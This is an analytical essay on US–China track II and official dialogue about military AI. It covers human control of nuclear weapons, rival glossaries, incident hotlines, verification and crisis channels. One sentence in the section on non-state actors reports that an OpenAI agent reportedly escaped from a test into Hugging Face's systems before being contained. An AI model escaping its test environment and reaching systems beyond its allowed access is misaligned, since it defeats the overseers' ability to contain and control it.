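Multilateral rules could cover dangers that the two countries can't manage between them. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) gives the example of security at biological laboratories, which every country with such laboratories has to improve. Rules could also bind other nuclear powers. But they take a long time to write. In a Tsinghua lecture covered by Yang, a reporter for the *South China Morning Post*, Robin Geiss, the head of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, said he thought a major global convention unlikely in the short term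 and urged governments and industry to turn to practical dialogue. R. David Edelman adds, in the Brookings podcast from Geneva, that intergovernmental bodies generally leave out companies, which build most of the technology. B's leaders also could not learn from a treaty, however good, why their satellite link had gone down.

Nobody in the Tsinghua group or among its American partners quite holds the strong version of the argument. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, another Beijing think tank, comes closest. In an essay that appears in AI Safety in China's survey of Chinese opinion, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, it argues that only China and the United States have the capacity, resources and convening power to lead other countries to an effective system of rules. This is a claim about who must lead, and it still leaves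 room for other countries to join.

The Tsinghua authors argue that US–China talks are necessary for part of the problem, which is much easier to defend than the claim that nothing else works. Xiao, in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, says that one country alone cannot manage some of the most serious risks. Qi wants to involve the United Nations and the five permanent members of its Security Council, though he expects slow progress and political resistance there. Fu Ying went further in the paired essays by Fu and Allen, writing that the problems "cannot be solved by any one or two countries alone". Edelman expects talks between the two powers to overlap with global efforts.

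### Why Allen wanted to start early

In 2020, John Allen argued for acting quickly because few people will support limits on a weapon once armed forces have bought it and written it into their plans and doctrine. He compared AI with cybersecurity, where serious debate about rules began only after the world had built its networks and attackers had started to exploit them. Most AI-enabled weapons were still immature, so he thought the two countries had a rare opportunity to agree on limits first.

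Much of that opportunity has gone. By June 2026 Qi was describing AI as widely integrated into both countries' weapons and support systems. In September Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, wrote that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one, and pointed to AI-directed strikes in the US-Israeli war with Iran. Allen's reasoning still applies to systems that neither side is known to have fielded, such as software with authority to launch nuclear weapons on its own. Early promises also have a drawback, because officers who have never used a weapon don't know what they would be giving up and may agree only to something vague.

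Allen was writing about restraint, but the group now wants mostly communication from talks, which doesn't require an army to give up anything it has paid for. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, makes this distinction about the dialogue and incident channel that the two governments agreed to set up in September. She classes them as voluntary confidence-building measures, not arms control, because they have no means of enforcement and would neither slow innovation nor change the balance of power.

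Washington and Moscow set up their hotline years after both had deployed nuclear weapons. Dong Ting recalls that during the Cuban Missile Crisis, one message from Khrushchev to Kennedy took close to twelve hours to receive and decode. The delay frightened both governments into setting up the hotline. China and the United States can likewise open a channel at any time, but they have reason to do it soon, because an incident might come first.

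### Trust or interest

Xiao wrote in November 2025 that rebuilding basic mutual trust was "the only viable path forward". In the same exchange, Sun Chenghao thought that even the most sophisticated technical scheme would not bring stability without political trust. Edelman disagrees because he thinks mutual interest has kept the unofficial talks going without trust.

Part of the dispute may come from different ideas about trust. According to Xiao (2026), in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, Western governments tend to see trust as something that rules and transparency build gradually, while Chinese diplomats more often treat it as a condition for cooperation. To the Chinese side, detailed arrangements with a distrusted rival in a sensitive field can seem to carry more risk than benefit. An American official might therefore offer to exchange information to build trust, and a Chinese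 official might reply that the exchange should wait until some trust exists.

In that same essay, published in March 2026, Xiao moved close to Edelman's position. She called "strategic mutual trust" on AI unrealistic and recommended limited technical cooperation to make miscalculation less likely. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, published in September, asks only for a "minimum level of mutual confidence". She suggests that governments could protect it by not imposing new sanctions just before a meeting. These statements may be consistent, since basic trust is less than strategic trust. Still, within four months she went from presenting trust as the only way forward to recommending cooperation that does not aim at it.

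The Americans also disagree among themselves. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, agrees with Edelman that the talks require mutual self-interest, not mutual trust. MacCarthy and Schonander, in Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, are closer to Xiao's 2025 position. They would let experts from government agencies meet regularly to share research, and would consider red lines only after these meetings had restored a minimum of trust.

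Experience with earlier talks suggests that the two sides' interests can at least keep a dialogue going. Godek and Elmgren argue in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* that Washington and Beijing can sustain talks on shared risks when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides find the talks useful. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, a standing arrangement for discussing safety at sea. It is harder, though, for either side to get the other to believe it in a crisis than to keep meeting.

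The effect of a call depends heavily on whether the caller is believed. Suppose that B has lost its satellite link and thinks an accident and an attack equally likely. A calls to say that it was an accident, as A certainly would if that were true. If B thinks an attacker would make the same claim nine times out of ten, the call raises B's estimate of an accident from 50 per cent to only about 53. If B thinks an attacker would make it only one time in ten, the estimate rises to about 91 per cent.

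B can reach the higher figure without trusting A's good intentions, as long as it thinks a lie by A would probably fail, for instance because A has to give details that B's technicians can check against their own records. Interest can start such an exchange, and evidence can then largely replace trust. Xiao's original position is more convincing for promises that B can't check, such as a pledge about the software inside a command bunker.

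### How soon to discuss weapons

Qi wants the two governments to treat military AI as a core issue in their security talks, "on a par with nuclear weapons and strategic stability". Sun (2026), in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, advises them to deepen the principles they already share instead of rushing into substantive military dialogue or technical cooperation. He says nuclear forces are too sensitive for much openness, and neither side can easily verify what the other does. He would start from the 2024 agreement on human control of nuclear weapons. He suggests that Britain, France and Russia could adopt it and the United Nations could take it up. China and the United States might later extend it to other strategic systems, after unofficial talks had identified which ones.

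The two scholars disagree less than this suggests. Qi would accept a very modest start, such as joint support for the principle that armies should use AI weapons only under certain conditions, even without working rules to apply it. Sun also wants Beijing and Washington to break nuclear systems and conflict scenarios into separate steps and look for the risks in each, which would be hard to do without discussing real weapons. In his reply to Sisson, he had already proposed advance notice of deployments and joint crisis simulations. The two differ mainly on the order of steps. Qi would put military AI high on the official agenda from the start, while Sun would have officials reaffirm principles as scholars and retired officers work on the details.

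With Sun's order, an accident may happen while officials are still reaffirming principles. Qi's order ties military AI to nuclear weapons, the subject on which both sides are most secretive. *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, offers a way round both problems. It concentrates on accident-prevention measures that would not put unrealistic limits on new weapons. Qi's idea of a narrow channel for clarifying strange events would be one such measure.

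Xiao has meanwhile moved away from weapons as the place to begin. At the Brookings webinar in January 2025 she said that scholars on both sides considered governing AI-enabled weapons, particularly autonomous ones, paramount. In May 2026 she called a sweeping framework unrealistic and recommended focusing on narrow areas of shared risk. By September she was describing misuse by non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminal groups, as "perhaps most promising" and the clearest opportunity for early cooperation. She thought the least sensitive subject might be the effect of AI on children, jobs and education, and that discussing it would let the governments show goodwill.

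Misuse by outsiders is an attractive topic for talks because neither government has to accuse the other. It also matches what Washington wanted, since Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May that the official talks would aim to stop powerful AI models from reaching non-state actors. Xiao complained in September that Beijing had not publicly set out a clear agenda of its own, so the United States was shaping many of the proposed topics. Lu Chuanying had earlier given another reason to prefer technical safety. He said negotiators spent years on rules for how states should behave in cyberspace, but governments ended up accusing one another of breaking them because nobody could easily verify compliance.

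The subject may be harder than it looks. Chinese companies publish powerful models that anyone can download, and restricting their release is one way to keep such models from criminals. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University warned in May against using AI security as a general excuse for controls on open-source models, and said that China would not accept being "folded passively" into rules Washington wrote alone. Xiao points out that open models can also help. When an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped from a test into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain it.

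Starting with non-state actors also changes the reason for talking. Terrorists who used AI to make a biological weapon would threaten both countries even if the two armed forces never misread each other, so this part of the case does not depend on Herz's argument. Cooperation against terrorists would also do little to stop one navy from mistaking another's malfunction for an attack.

Cyberattacks involve both subjects, because the work of criminals can look like the work of a government. The crisis between A and B began with a gang. If officials on both sides had already met to discuss such gangs, B could have asked A's officials about the intrusion, and A might have found out sooner what its program had done. Xiao proposes a similar arrangement, with emergency contact points between agencies that could grow into a fuller crisis mechanism. It would work only if the officials who dealt with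 criminals could quickly reach the commanders deciding whether to move the missiles.

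## Proposals on human control, shared definitions and forbidden uses

Officials can more easily explain an autonomous system's alarming behavior if both governments have already agreed what such systems may do. Members of the Tsinghua–Brookings group have proposed such agreements since 2020. Under these proposals, each military would keep people in charge of certain decisions and give up a few uses of AI, and the two sides would explain what they mean by terms such as "human control". None would stop either country from building AI into its armed forces.

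### Grading weapons and limiting targets and data

In a December 2020 essay paired with one by Allen, Fu Ying reported a Chinese proposal to grade weapons by how much they do without a person. The five levels are semi-automated, partially automated, conditionally automated, highly automated and fully automated. The last four names match the scale engineers use for self-driving cars, on which a "conditionally" automated car drives itself but its driver must be ready to take over. Fu hoped clear levels would help armies define the role of people in using each weapon.

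She named the levels without defining them. Suppose a drone picks its own target and fires after ten seconds unless its operator objects. One army might call it conditionally automated because the operator can step in, and another might call it highly automated because it fires if the operator is busy. A software update could also move the drone up a level. To use the scale, both militaries would have to classify their weapons by the same tests, specify the human's role at each level and recheck the classifications after every major update.

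The group initially discussed limits on targets, including possible "AI-free zones", but neither essay names a target or a zone. Each military would have to build any such limits into its weapons. A ban on attacking certain places would be easier to obey than a ban on attacking certain types of target, because a drone needs only its location to comply. Under a ban on attacking ferry terminals, a drone could still attack one if it mistook it for a radar station.

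Fu wanted armies to collect enough training data lawfully, label it accurately and check it for tampering. A careful army would do most of this anyway. The group's first agenda also included a promise not to corrupt each other's training data. This would demand more, because intelligence services would have to give up a useful form of sabotage, and a victim might never notice a violation.

According to Fu, both teams also thought that countries should prohibit decision aids that are "not cognizant of responsibility or risk". Read literally, this would prohibit all AI decision aids, since Fu argued in the same essay that no approach to AI reproduces human responsibility. In Allen's more modest summary, both teams affirmed that AI-enabled weapons should operate under "appropriate human oversight or control". This wording does not specify whether a person must approve each strike or only watch.

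### Two glossaries

The teams also found that they used the same words in different senses. By February 2023 the Chinese experts had proposed 64 terms for explanation and the Americans 42, and they had reached a joint interpretation of 25, according to Tsinghua CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024). Each team then wrote its own unofficial glossary so that readers could see where the meanings differed. The American glossary appeared in August 2024 and has been expanded twice since.

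The two sides define "meaningful human control" differently. Many governments and campaigners use the phrase when they discuss autonomous weapons, but Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) notes that the phrase is not an official Chinese military term. The Chinese experts take it to mean that a person confirms what the weapon is doing at critical points, such as when it verifies a target, when it aims and before it strikes. The American definition in Brookings (2024) requires that operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon, that they know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to ensure they act lawfully, and that proper design, testing and training give them effective control.

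An operator who presses "confirm" three times in six seconds without looking at the evidence might satisfy the Chinese definition but would fail the American one. Conversely, a well-informed captain might release a thoroughly tested missile that searches a stretch of sea for an hour and strikes any enemy warship it finds. That decision could meet the American conditions but fail the Chinese definition, because nobody confirmed the particular ship before the strike. If both governments promised "meaningful human control", each could sincerely follow its own definition and accuse the other of cheating.

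The definitions of autonomous weapons are even further apart. The American glossary uses the Pentagon's definition, a weapon that can select and engage targets without further intervention once someone has activated it, even if an operator can override it. The Chinese glossary quotes a 2022 working paper in which the Chinese government divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon has at least five features:

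- It carries enough force to kill.
- Nobody intervenes or controls it at any point in its mission.
- Nobody can stop it once it is active.
- It kills regardless of conditions, places and targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and extends its own functions beyond what people predicted.

A weapon is banned only if it has all five characteristics, so an army could avoid the ban by fitting an off switch, and few generals would want a weapon without one. "Acceptable" weapons must let people intervene at any time, which is a much stricter requirement. Many real weapons would fit neither category. For example, a homing missile that nobody can recall after launch is not "unacceptable" under the Chinese definition because it does not learn, but it is not "acceptable" either because people cannot intervene.

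In Tsinghua CISS's later *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), Li Qiang, a specialist in military law at China University of Political Science and Law, defines "loss of control" to include any system that fails to operate in line with the goals people intended. The American definition requires that people be unable to direct or oversee the system. A drone that bombs the wrong building and then returns when its operator recalls it would meet Li's definition but not the American one. If the two governments used these definitions and agreed to tell each other about every loss of control, they would report different events.

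### Which systems need a person

Sun Chenghao, in his November 2025 reply to Sisson, would match the kind of human control to the kind of system. A person "in the loop" must approve each action, a person "on the loop" supervises and can stop the system, and a system with people "out of the loop" works without them. Sun would require a person in or on the loop for nuclear command and for identifying targets in lethal operations. He would gradually let some reconnaissance and logistics systems operate without people, provided that they are reliable and that others can check them and trace what they did.

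Applying this would require each military to sort its software by function, and the boundaries would be hard to draw. A supervised system goes ahead unless somebody stops it. That may be fine for software that reroutes messages around a broken link in a nuclear network, but it would be reckless for a launch. Reconnaissance software is just as hard to classify. Sun would relax control where a system does not directly cause deaths. In the crisis between A and B, however, A's reconnaissance software killed nobody, but its report that B's missile launchers were moving could have led A to attack them. Software that watches another country's nuclear forces probably belongs in a stricter category.

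Sun worries that human approval is often a formality, so he asks governments to show that their control is genuine, but he proposes no test. A government could disclose how long operators have to review each target. If a program recommends 600 targets in an eight-hour shift, for example, its operator has 48 seconds for each. An army could also plant false targets among the recommendations and count how many its operators catch, but it would probably not show the results to a rival, who could learn from them how to overwhelm the operators.

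### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

So far the two governments have jointly accepted one specific principle of human control. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). They also stressed the need to consider the risks of military AI and to develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner". Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the two countries had never made the nuclear statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). The official Chinese summary echoed that statement, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn.

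The Lima sentence on nuclear weapons does not mention AI. Because it comes in a paragraph about AI, readers have taken it as a promise that no AI system will order a launch, but a simple automatic trigger would break it too. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired American lieutenant general, explains that the decision is only a small part of the whole system. He lists five functions in American nuclear doctrine: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, making the decision and directing the forces that carry it out. The Lima sentence covers the decision and perhaps its execution, but not the planning and monitoring through which a president learns what is happening and what the choices are. *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability*, from RSIS, a research school in Singapore, also distinguishes the decision from AI inside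 nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

Shanahan thinks the gap extends beyond the nuclear network. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and many more conventional sensors and intelligence programs can feed into them. A staff officer could use a chatbot to summarise a crisis, and a colleague could copy the summary into a nuclear planning paper without saying where it came from. Shanahan wants American leaders to require staff to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

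The statement also does not define "human control" or provide a way to verify it. It is not legally binding on either government, and it does not involve the other nuclear powers.

Broader wording already existed in 2022, when, as Shanahan notes, Britain, France and the United States promised to keep people involved in "all actions critical to informing and executing" nuclear decisions. The word "informing" would cover early warning and intelligence. In September 2024, 60 of about 100 countries at a summit in Seoul adopted a similar non-binding pledge, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*, but China did not. Two months later Xi accepted the narrower sentence in Lima. China may have had other objections to the Seoul document, but the sequence suggests that Beijing finds it easier to promise human control of the final decision than of everything leading up to it. Washington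 has also hesitated over the broader language, which the State Department dropped from the final version of its own declaration on military AI.

Sun describes the Lima principle as keeping nuclear weapons "always under human control", which is broader than what the presidents said. Sun's wording could include deploying the weapons, choosing their targets and guarding them. Officials trying to reaffirm the principle might therefore find they disagree about what it covers.

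### Proposals to extend it

Members of the group have proposed several additions. Sun published his in May 2026. Sisson and Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University published theirs that September in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, which AsiaOne summarised.

| Proposal | What each military would have to accept | What it could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | A person decides whether to use nuclear weapons | Use AI in warning, intelligence and planning |
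| Kahl, November 2025 | No use of AI to interfere with the other side's NC3 | Attack NC3 by other means |
| Sun, May 2026 | The 2024 principle also covers other strategic systems | Use AI in the same supporting roles |
| Sisson, September 2026 | Only a person may start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other side's NC3 or strategically important infrastructure | Order such an attack |
| Jiang, September 2026 | AI never decides alone to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and both sides protect infrastructure such as energy, finance and healthcare | Use AI in an attack on command systems that a person orders |

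Sun names three other nuclear powers, Britain, France and Russia, as candidates to adopt the 2024 principle. Britain and France have already made broader commitments, so only Russia would be promising something substantially new. Extending the principle to other strategic systems could constrain each military more, depending on which systems it covered. If it covered missile defence, for example, an interceptor crew might have to wait for a person's order with only minutes to act.

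Sisson's rule guards against software that malfunctions, exceeds its instructions or falls under someone else's control. It would still let a government order an attack, so it would do little to reassure a country that feared a deliberate strike on its command network. Colin Kahl's pledge would forbid deliberate AI-enabled attacks as well, but it would be harder to keep, because programmers now use AI for much ordinary work, and a hostile program written with AI's help might already break it.

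Neither rule would clearly have prevented the crisis between A and B. A's program had no information that the computer it disabled belonged to a ground station that carried nuclear orders. A could reliably obey Sisson's rule only if it required a person's approval for every action its software took abroad, or if B told it which computers to avoid, which would give A a list of targets. In September 2026 Xiao suggested that the two governments identify protected categories of critical infrastructure and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. This approach would work better for hospitals and power stations, whose existence is public, than for nuclear command links.

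Jiang also asked for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries could not use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy. He had already acknowledged the difficulty in May, when he called for more research on actual military uses to establish what such control looks like in practice. Requiring an informed person to confirm each critical step could combine the two glossaries. This would slow both militaries, because American commanders could no longer approve a whole search in advance and a quick confirmation would no longer be enough for the Chinese.

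The phrase "red line" also needs careful definition. In the November 2025 exchange, Sun used it for military uses of AI that China, the United States and other technological powers would all treat as forbidden, much like a taboo. Xiao used it for sensitive subjects on which the two governments should not try to cooperate, and asked them not to keep adding to the list. Nuclear command could fall under both meanings, so an official told that it was a red line would not know whether the other side was offering to restrain itself or refusing to talk.

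Kahl proposed two further limits that have less to do with nuclear weapons. Neither side would use AI to simulate or manipulate official communications between the two governments and militaries. In peacetime and routine encounters, such as one navy following another's ship, no weapon would fire without a person's explicit authorisation.

### Why Sun opposes a complete ban

Sun thinks a complete ban on AI in NC3 is unrealistic, so he wants the two sides to agree on which uses to forbid. He tells them to weigh the benefits of AI but does not spell them out. Shanahan lists several that other scholars have suggested, including better early warning, more consistent tracking of an adversary's forces, and safer warheads. The equipment that nuclear and conventional forces share is another reason to avoid a complete ban, although Sun does not make this connection. If nobody can separate the two missions,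 a ban on AI in the nuclear network would also significantly restrict conventional operations.

The American military has shown that it would resist. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, told the Senate in March 2025 that his command would use AI to speed up decisions while people kept authority over it. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute wrote in February 2026 that both countries appeared to be bringing AI further into nuclear and related systems, according to AsiaOne.

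Others still want nuclear command kept apart from AI. In the lecture covered by Yang, Robin Geiss of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research listed this among the principles that countries broadly accept. He also suggested a moratorium on crossing certain technical thresholds, which scientists would define. A ban is simpler, because an officer need not judge whether a program's task is important enough for the rule to apply. Sun's approach requires the two governments to divide nuclear command into steps and agree on each one. It is more realistic, but they would have to define the limits of each exception, and the systems change constantly.

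### Why the promises are hard to check

Neither side could easily tell whether the other was keeping any of these promises. Kahl calls part of the difficulty a "double-distinguishability problem". First, research on past arms control suggests that states struggle to limit a technology when its military and civilian uses look alike, and the same AI software can run on military and civilian networks. Second, a drone that uses AI looks much like one that does not.

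Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't show whether a drone waits for its operator's approval. Inspectors might find out by examining the software, but they would also see the drone's weaknesses, and its owner could install a different version the next day. Kahl expects such worries about security and espionage to discourage governments from signing agreements. Human control is even harder to inspect because it depends on what officers do in a few seconds inside a command post. Complete access to the code would not show whether they would read the evidence in a crisis or simply press the button.

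Published rules help a little, because foreign readers can study them. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons dates from 2012 and took its current form in January 2023. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not fix a level or ban such weapons. This standard is weaker than meaningful human control as the American glossary defines it. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli 2026) argues that the Defense Department should keep meaningful human control of AI.

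Chinese officials have used firmer language but given fewer details. Jiang Bin, a defence ministry spokesman, said in March 2026 that people must control all relevant weapon systems, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). He also objected to giving algorithms "the power to determine life and death", as TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits* reported. Li Chijiang, a foreign ministry arms control official, took the same position on "relevant" weapons at an international summit on military AI, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. The word "relevant" leaves Beijing free to decide which weapons count. China has published no counterpart to the directive that outsiders could compare with its practice.

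A Chinese officer could in turn doubt that the American rules will last. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington group, says the Trump administration pushed the AI company Anthropic to remove its requirements for a human in the loop. Jiang Bin was answering a question about reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of companies' AI. The directive binds American officers more firmly than a speech would, but less firmly than a treaty, because the Pentagon can withdraw it.

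### What a promise can do without inspection

A promise needs little checking if neither side wants to break it. A president gains nothing in peacetime by letting a computer order a nuclear launch. But a leader who fears that a first strike would kill everyone entitled to give the order may want a system that retaliates by itself. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic one for this reason. Such a leader would give something up by keeping to the Lima statement, but most leaders would not. Kahl's pledge on NC3 is much more tempting to break, because disrupting the enemy's command could bring a large advantage in a war and the victim might never prove that the attacker had used AI.

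Promises can also affect decisions at home. An engineer who proposes an automatic launch system has to explain why it does not contradict what the president has said, and a cautious officer can quote the president in reply. A promise may also calm fears abroad. Shanahan argues that the mere perception that a state is reducing human oversight of its nuclear weapons could be destabilising. He wants the leaders of nuclear states to affirm publicly that people will oversee every aspect of deploying and using those weapons.

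But a promise of human control can also make an accident look deliberate. Suppose B expects A's software to attack B's satellite links by accident about as often as A attacks them deliberately. B would then think any given attack was as likely to be an accident as not. Now suppose A promises that only a person can start such attacks, and B believes this will prevent nine in ten accidents. B would then expect one accident for every ten deliberate attacks, so it would put the chance that any given attack was an accident at only about 9 per cent. Attacks would fall by almost half, but each would be more alarming. If A's software then broke the rule by mistake, B would be about 91 per cent sure that a person had ordered the attack.

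This is a strong reason for governments to make only promises that match how their own machines will behave, and to pair those promises with a way to admit failures quickly. It also strengthens Sun's demand that governments be able to demonstrate control.

Kahl responds to the verification problem by looking for "no-regrets" measures, steps worth taking even if the other side does not keep its word. One example is requiring a person's order before a cyberattack on nuclear command, because A does not want its own software to start a nuclear war, whatever B does. Requiring approval for every shot by a ship's defences in wartime would not meet this standard, because a crew that waits may lose the ship. Kahl's rule for routine encounters avoids that problem by applying only in peacetime, when a few extra seconds usually do little harm. The two navies and air forces also meet often, so each would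 learn over time whether the other's machines behaved as if someone was in charge, even though neither could see who had authorised what.

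## Proposals for incident channels, notification and shared records

A government that has promised to keep its military AI under human control needs a quick way to admit when a system has acted outside that control. Members of the Tsinghua–Brookings group have proposed several ways to do this. They also want the two militaries to exchange notices and records in calmer times, partly because a government is more likely to believe a rival's explanation if it already knows that rival's systems and habits.

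### Finding out what happened

In the collection by Xiao and colleagues, Qi Haotian proposes a channel with a deliberately small job. Officials would not use it to end the crisis or to settle who was to blame. They would use it to establish a few facts about a strange event that might involve AI. Did the event really happen, or was a sensor wrong? Is a system merely working badly? Has somebody faked the signals? Is the trouble in one place only, or is it spreading? Qi also lists what the two sides should be able to exchange quickly:

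- the period in which the event happened
- the sector it affected
- how confident each side is, provisionally, about who caused it
- any signs that somebody faked the evidence
- the steps each side has taken to contain it

In the cyber crisis between A and B, A's program disabled a computer at B's ground station, and A's leaders honestly denied it because nobody had told them. Over Qi's channel, B could have reported that it lost its satellite link between 02:10 and 02:14. A's technicians could then have searched those four minutes of records, and would probably have found that their own program had acted abroad. The channel would therefore help A find out what happened as well as tell B about it. This would require B to be willing to report the damage. B would not have to mention that the satellite carries nuclear orders, but A might guess that from how quickly B complained.

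Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University wants a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents. According to AsiaOne, one government could use it to tell the other that an unusual operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The last message may be the most useful, because an honest government can send it before it knows what happened. A's leaders could have sent it within minutes and would not have had to take back a false denial. An attacker could send it just as easily, so B would want a deadline for the next message.

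In May 2026 Jiang had also recommended a crisis mechanism with agreed protocols for emergencies involving unmanned equipment and space assets. Such a protocol could specify, for instance, whether a navy may take aboard a rival's drone that it finds adrift, and how soon it must return the drone.

Jiang himself warns that automated cyber exchanges could escalate too fast for people to intervene. If two defensive programs attack each other for ninety seconds, the exchange will be over before officers can use a hotline. Only limits on the software can prevent such an exchange. A hotline could still affect the slower decisions that follow, such as whether to send missile launchers out of their bases.

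### How far a message can reassure

As with A's call about the satellite link, a message has less effect if an attacker could easily send it too. In an invented example of 100 attacks and 100 accidents, the government responsible denies attacking in 90 of the accidents and 60 of the attacks. A denial alone therefore lowers the probability of an attack only from 50 per cent to 40.

If the message has to include data that B can check, innocent governments might still be able to send it in 90 cases but attackers in only 10. The probability of an attack after B receives the message would then fall to 10 per cent.

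B's earlier beliefs also matter. If B is already 90 per cent sure of an attack because the two navies have been confronting each other for a week, a bare denial leaves it about 86 per cent sure. The checkable data lowers its confidence to 50 per cent, which is a large change but may not be enough to reassure leaders who fear losing their missiles.

The second result depends on the attacker's 10 per cent, and Qi's list may not achieve that figure. An attacker knows when it struck and which sector it hit, so it can report both correctly. Its stated confidence about who was responsible is only an opinion. Containment is better evidence because B can see whether the intrusions stop, although an attacker that has already done the damage it wanted can also stop. Most of Qi's items would help the two sides agree on what happened but do less to show whether it was intentional.

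Sun Chenghao, in his reply to Sisson, says crisis channels should include technical means of telling a genuine failure from a deliberate hostile act, but he does not describe them. Records from before the incident are probably the best candidate. If A could show that the same program had wrongly disabled one of A's own computers a week earlier, B would have good reason to believe that a fault caused the incident.

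B would still want to know that A had not just fabricated the record. A could send B a daily digital fingerprint of its logs, a short code computed from their contents. B could learn nothing about the logs from the code, but if A later handed over a log, B could check that it had not changed since A sent the code. An attacker might still plant false entries months ahead, but this takes more preparation than making a false claim by telephone.

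### Forged videos and forged callers

For incidents that involve suspected synthetic media, Dong Ting of CISS proposes adding a few hours to the existing crisis-communication arrangements for the two governments to consult and verify before either issues a political response. That would be too little time for a forensic examination, but the accused government could, for example, show where an admiral in a suspect recording had been that evening, or hand over the orders the fleet had really received.

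The arrangement could also help a leader answer an angry public by pointing out that both governments were following an agreed procedure. But if the video is genuine, the pause gives the attacker a few hours. Dong's wording covers only the political response, so the armed forces could still take shelter or raise their defences in the meantime.

She also wants the two countries' technical standards for content provenance to be compatible, so that a label recording where an image came from stays readable across the border. She expects that either side could then trace a video, whichever country's AI tool produced it. This is too optimistic, because forgers can use software that adds no label or strip the label out. The labels could be more useful on genuine recordings. If a navy routinely marked all its official footage, it could point out that the admiral's supposed order had no mark.

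Colin Kahl worries that a forger might call one government on the official line in the voice of the other's defence minister. Besides the pledge not to imitate each other's communications, he proposes agreed ways of verifying text and voice. The two sides might, for example, exchange code words in advance and change them daily. Unless it was stolen, a code would also stop a criminal gang or a third country, which the pledge would not bind.

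### Advance notice and reports afterwards

Kahl proposes that each side notify the other of peacetime exercises that use AI, such as those with drone swarms, and share the safety lessons afterwards. If one side announces that 300 drones will fly over a certain stretch of sea next Tuesday, the other side's radar crews will be less alarmed when they appear. An unannounced swarm would then stand out more. But a country can prepare an attack under cover of an exercise, so the other side would still watch the drones and would worry if they left the announced area.

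Deciding which exercises count would soon become difficult. A rule based on visible features, such as any flight of more than fifty drones, would be easier to follow than one based on the drones' software. In 2014 the two governments agreed to notify each other of major military activities, and they could add drone swarms to that understanding.

Sun asks for advance notice of deployments, which is a bigger request than notice of exercises. An exercise ends within days, but a deployed system stays in service, and its owner may have hoped to keep it secret. Sun wants to slow an arms race by making each side less suspicious, but the notices could speed it up if each one pushed the other side to catch up. Still, a rival's intelligence service will discover many of the systems anyway, and a government that learns of a weapon this way may imagine there are several more.

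Sun would add reports after operations. A useful report might cover whether the system did what its operators expected, who could have stopped it, and whether anyone had to. An army would be reluctant to write one after an embarrassing failure, because its rival could publish it. Kahl's version covers only exercises, so it would require less candour, and commanders could try it first.

His proposal on testing would reveal more about how each military works. The two sides would exchange their principles for testing AI in reconnaissance, command and weapons, and explain how they document the results, without sharing any code. An American officer might learn, say, that the Chinese navy tests a ship's software again after every update, or that it doesn't. Either answer would help the officer judge whether a malfunction could plausibly explain an incident. But as with a promise of human control,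 a rival convinced that the testing was good would be more likely to mistake the next accident for an attack.

### Error logs and joint simulations

Sun's error logs would start with failures that engineers can understand, such as a flaw in the program, bad data or a disconnected sensor, and sort them by type and consequence. For errors that nobody can explain, Sun proposes regular reports of every case in which a system's decision differed sharply from what people expected. His examples are an autonomous drone that picks the wrong target and a missile defence system that fails to recognise an incoming threat.

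With enough entries, engineers could begin to separate the system's own limits from outside causes. If a drone misidentified 2 per cent of its targets in both clear weather and fog, but 15 per cent when somebody was jamming its signals, they would look first at the jamming. If it misidentified 10 per cent everywhere, they would look at the model.

Sun leaves open whether the other government would see these logs. Each military would benefit from keeping them even if it showed them to nobody, so they are a good example of Kahl's "no-regrets" measures. Sharing them is much harder, because an army that learns that jamming multiplies its rival's errors would know to use jamming in a war. The two sides could more easily exchange totals by category, or withhold the details until an incident made one entry worth revealing.

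The games that Jacquelyn Schneider ran at the unofficial talks are a precedent for joint crisis simulations. Sun proposes simulations for governments, and suggests accidental escalation on a land border or in disputed waters as a subject. Serving officers would hide some of their real procedures, so neither side could learn for certain how the other would behave. But they could practise filling in Qi's list and time how long each government takes to reply.

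Such work can have close ties to the armed forces. The Quincy Institute's *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis* (2026) is a crisis manual that draws on a long-running project with the China Foundation for International and Strategic Studies, which has links to the Chinese military. The US Defense Intelligence Agency and US Pacific Command funded the project.

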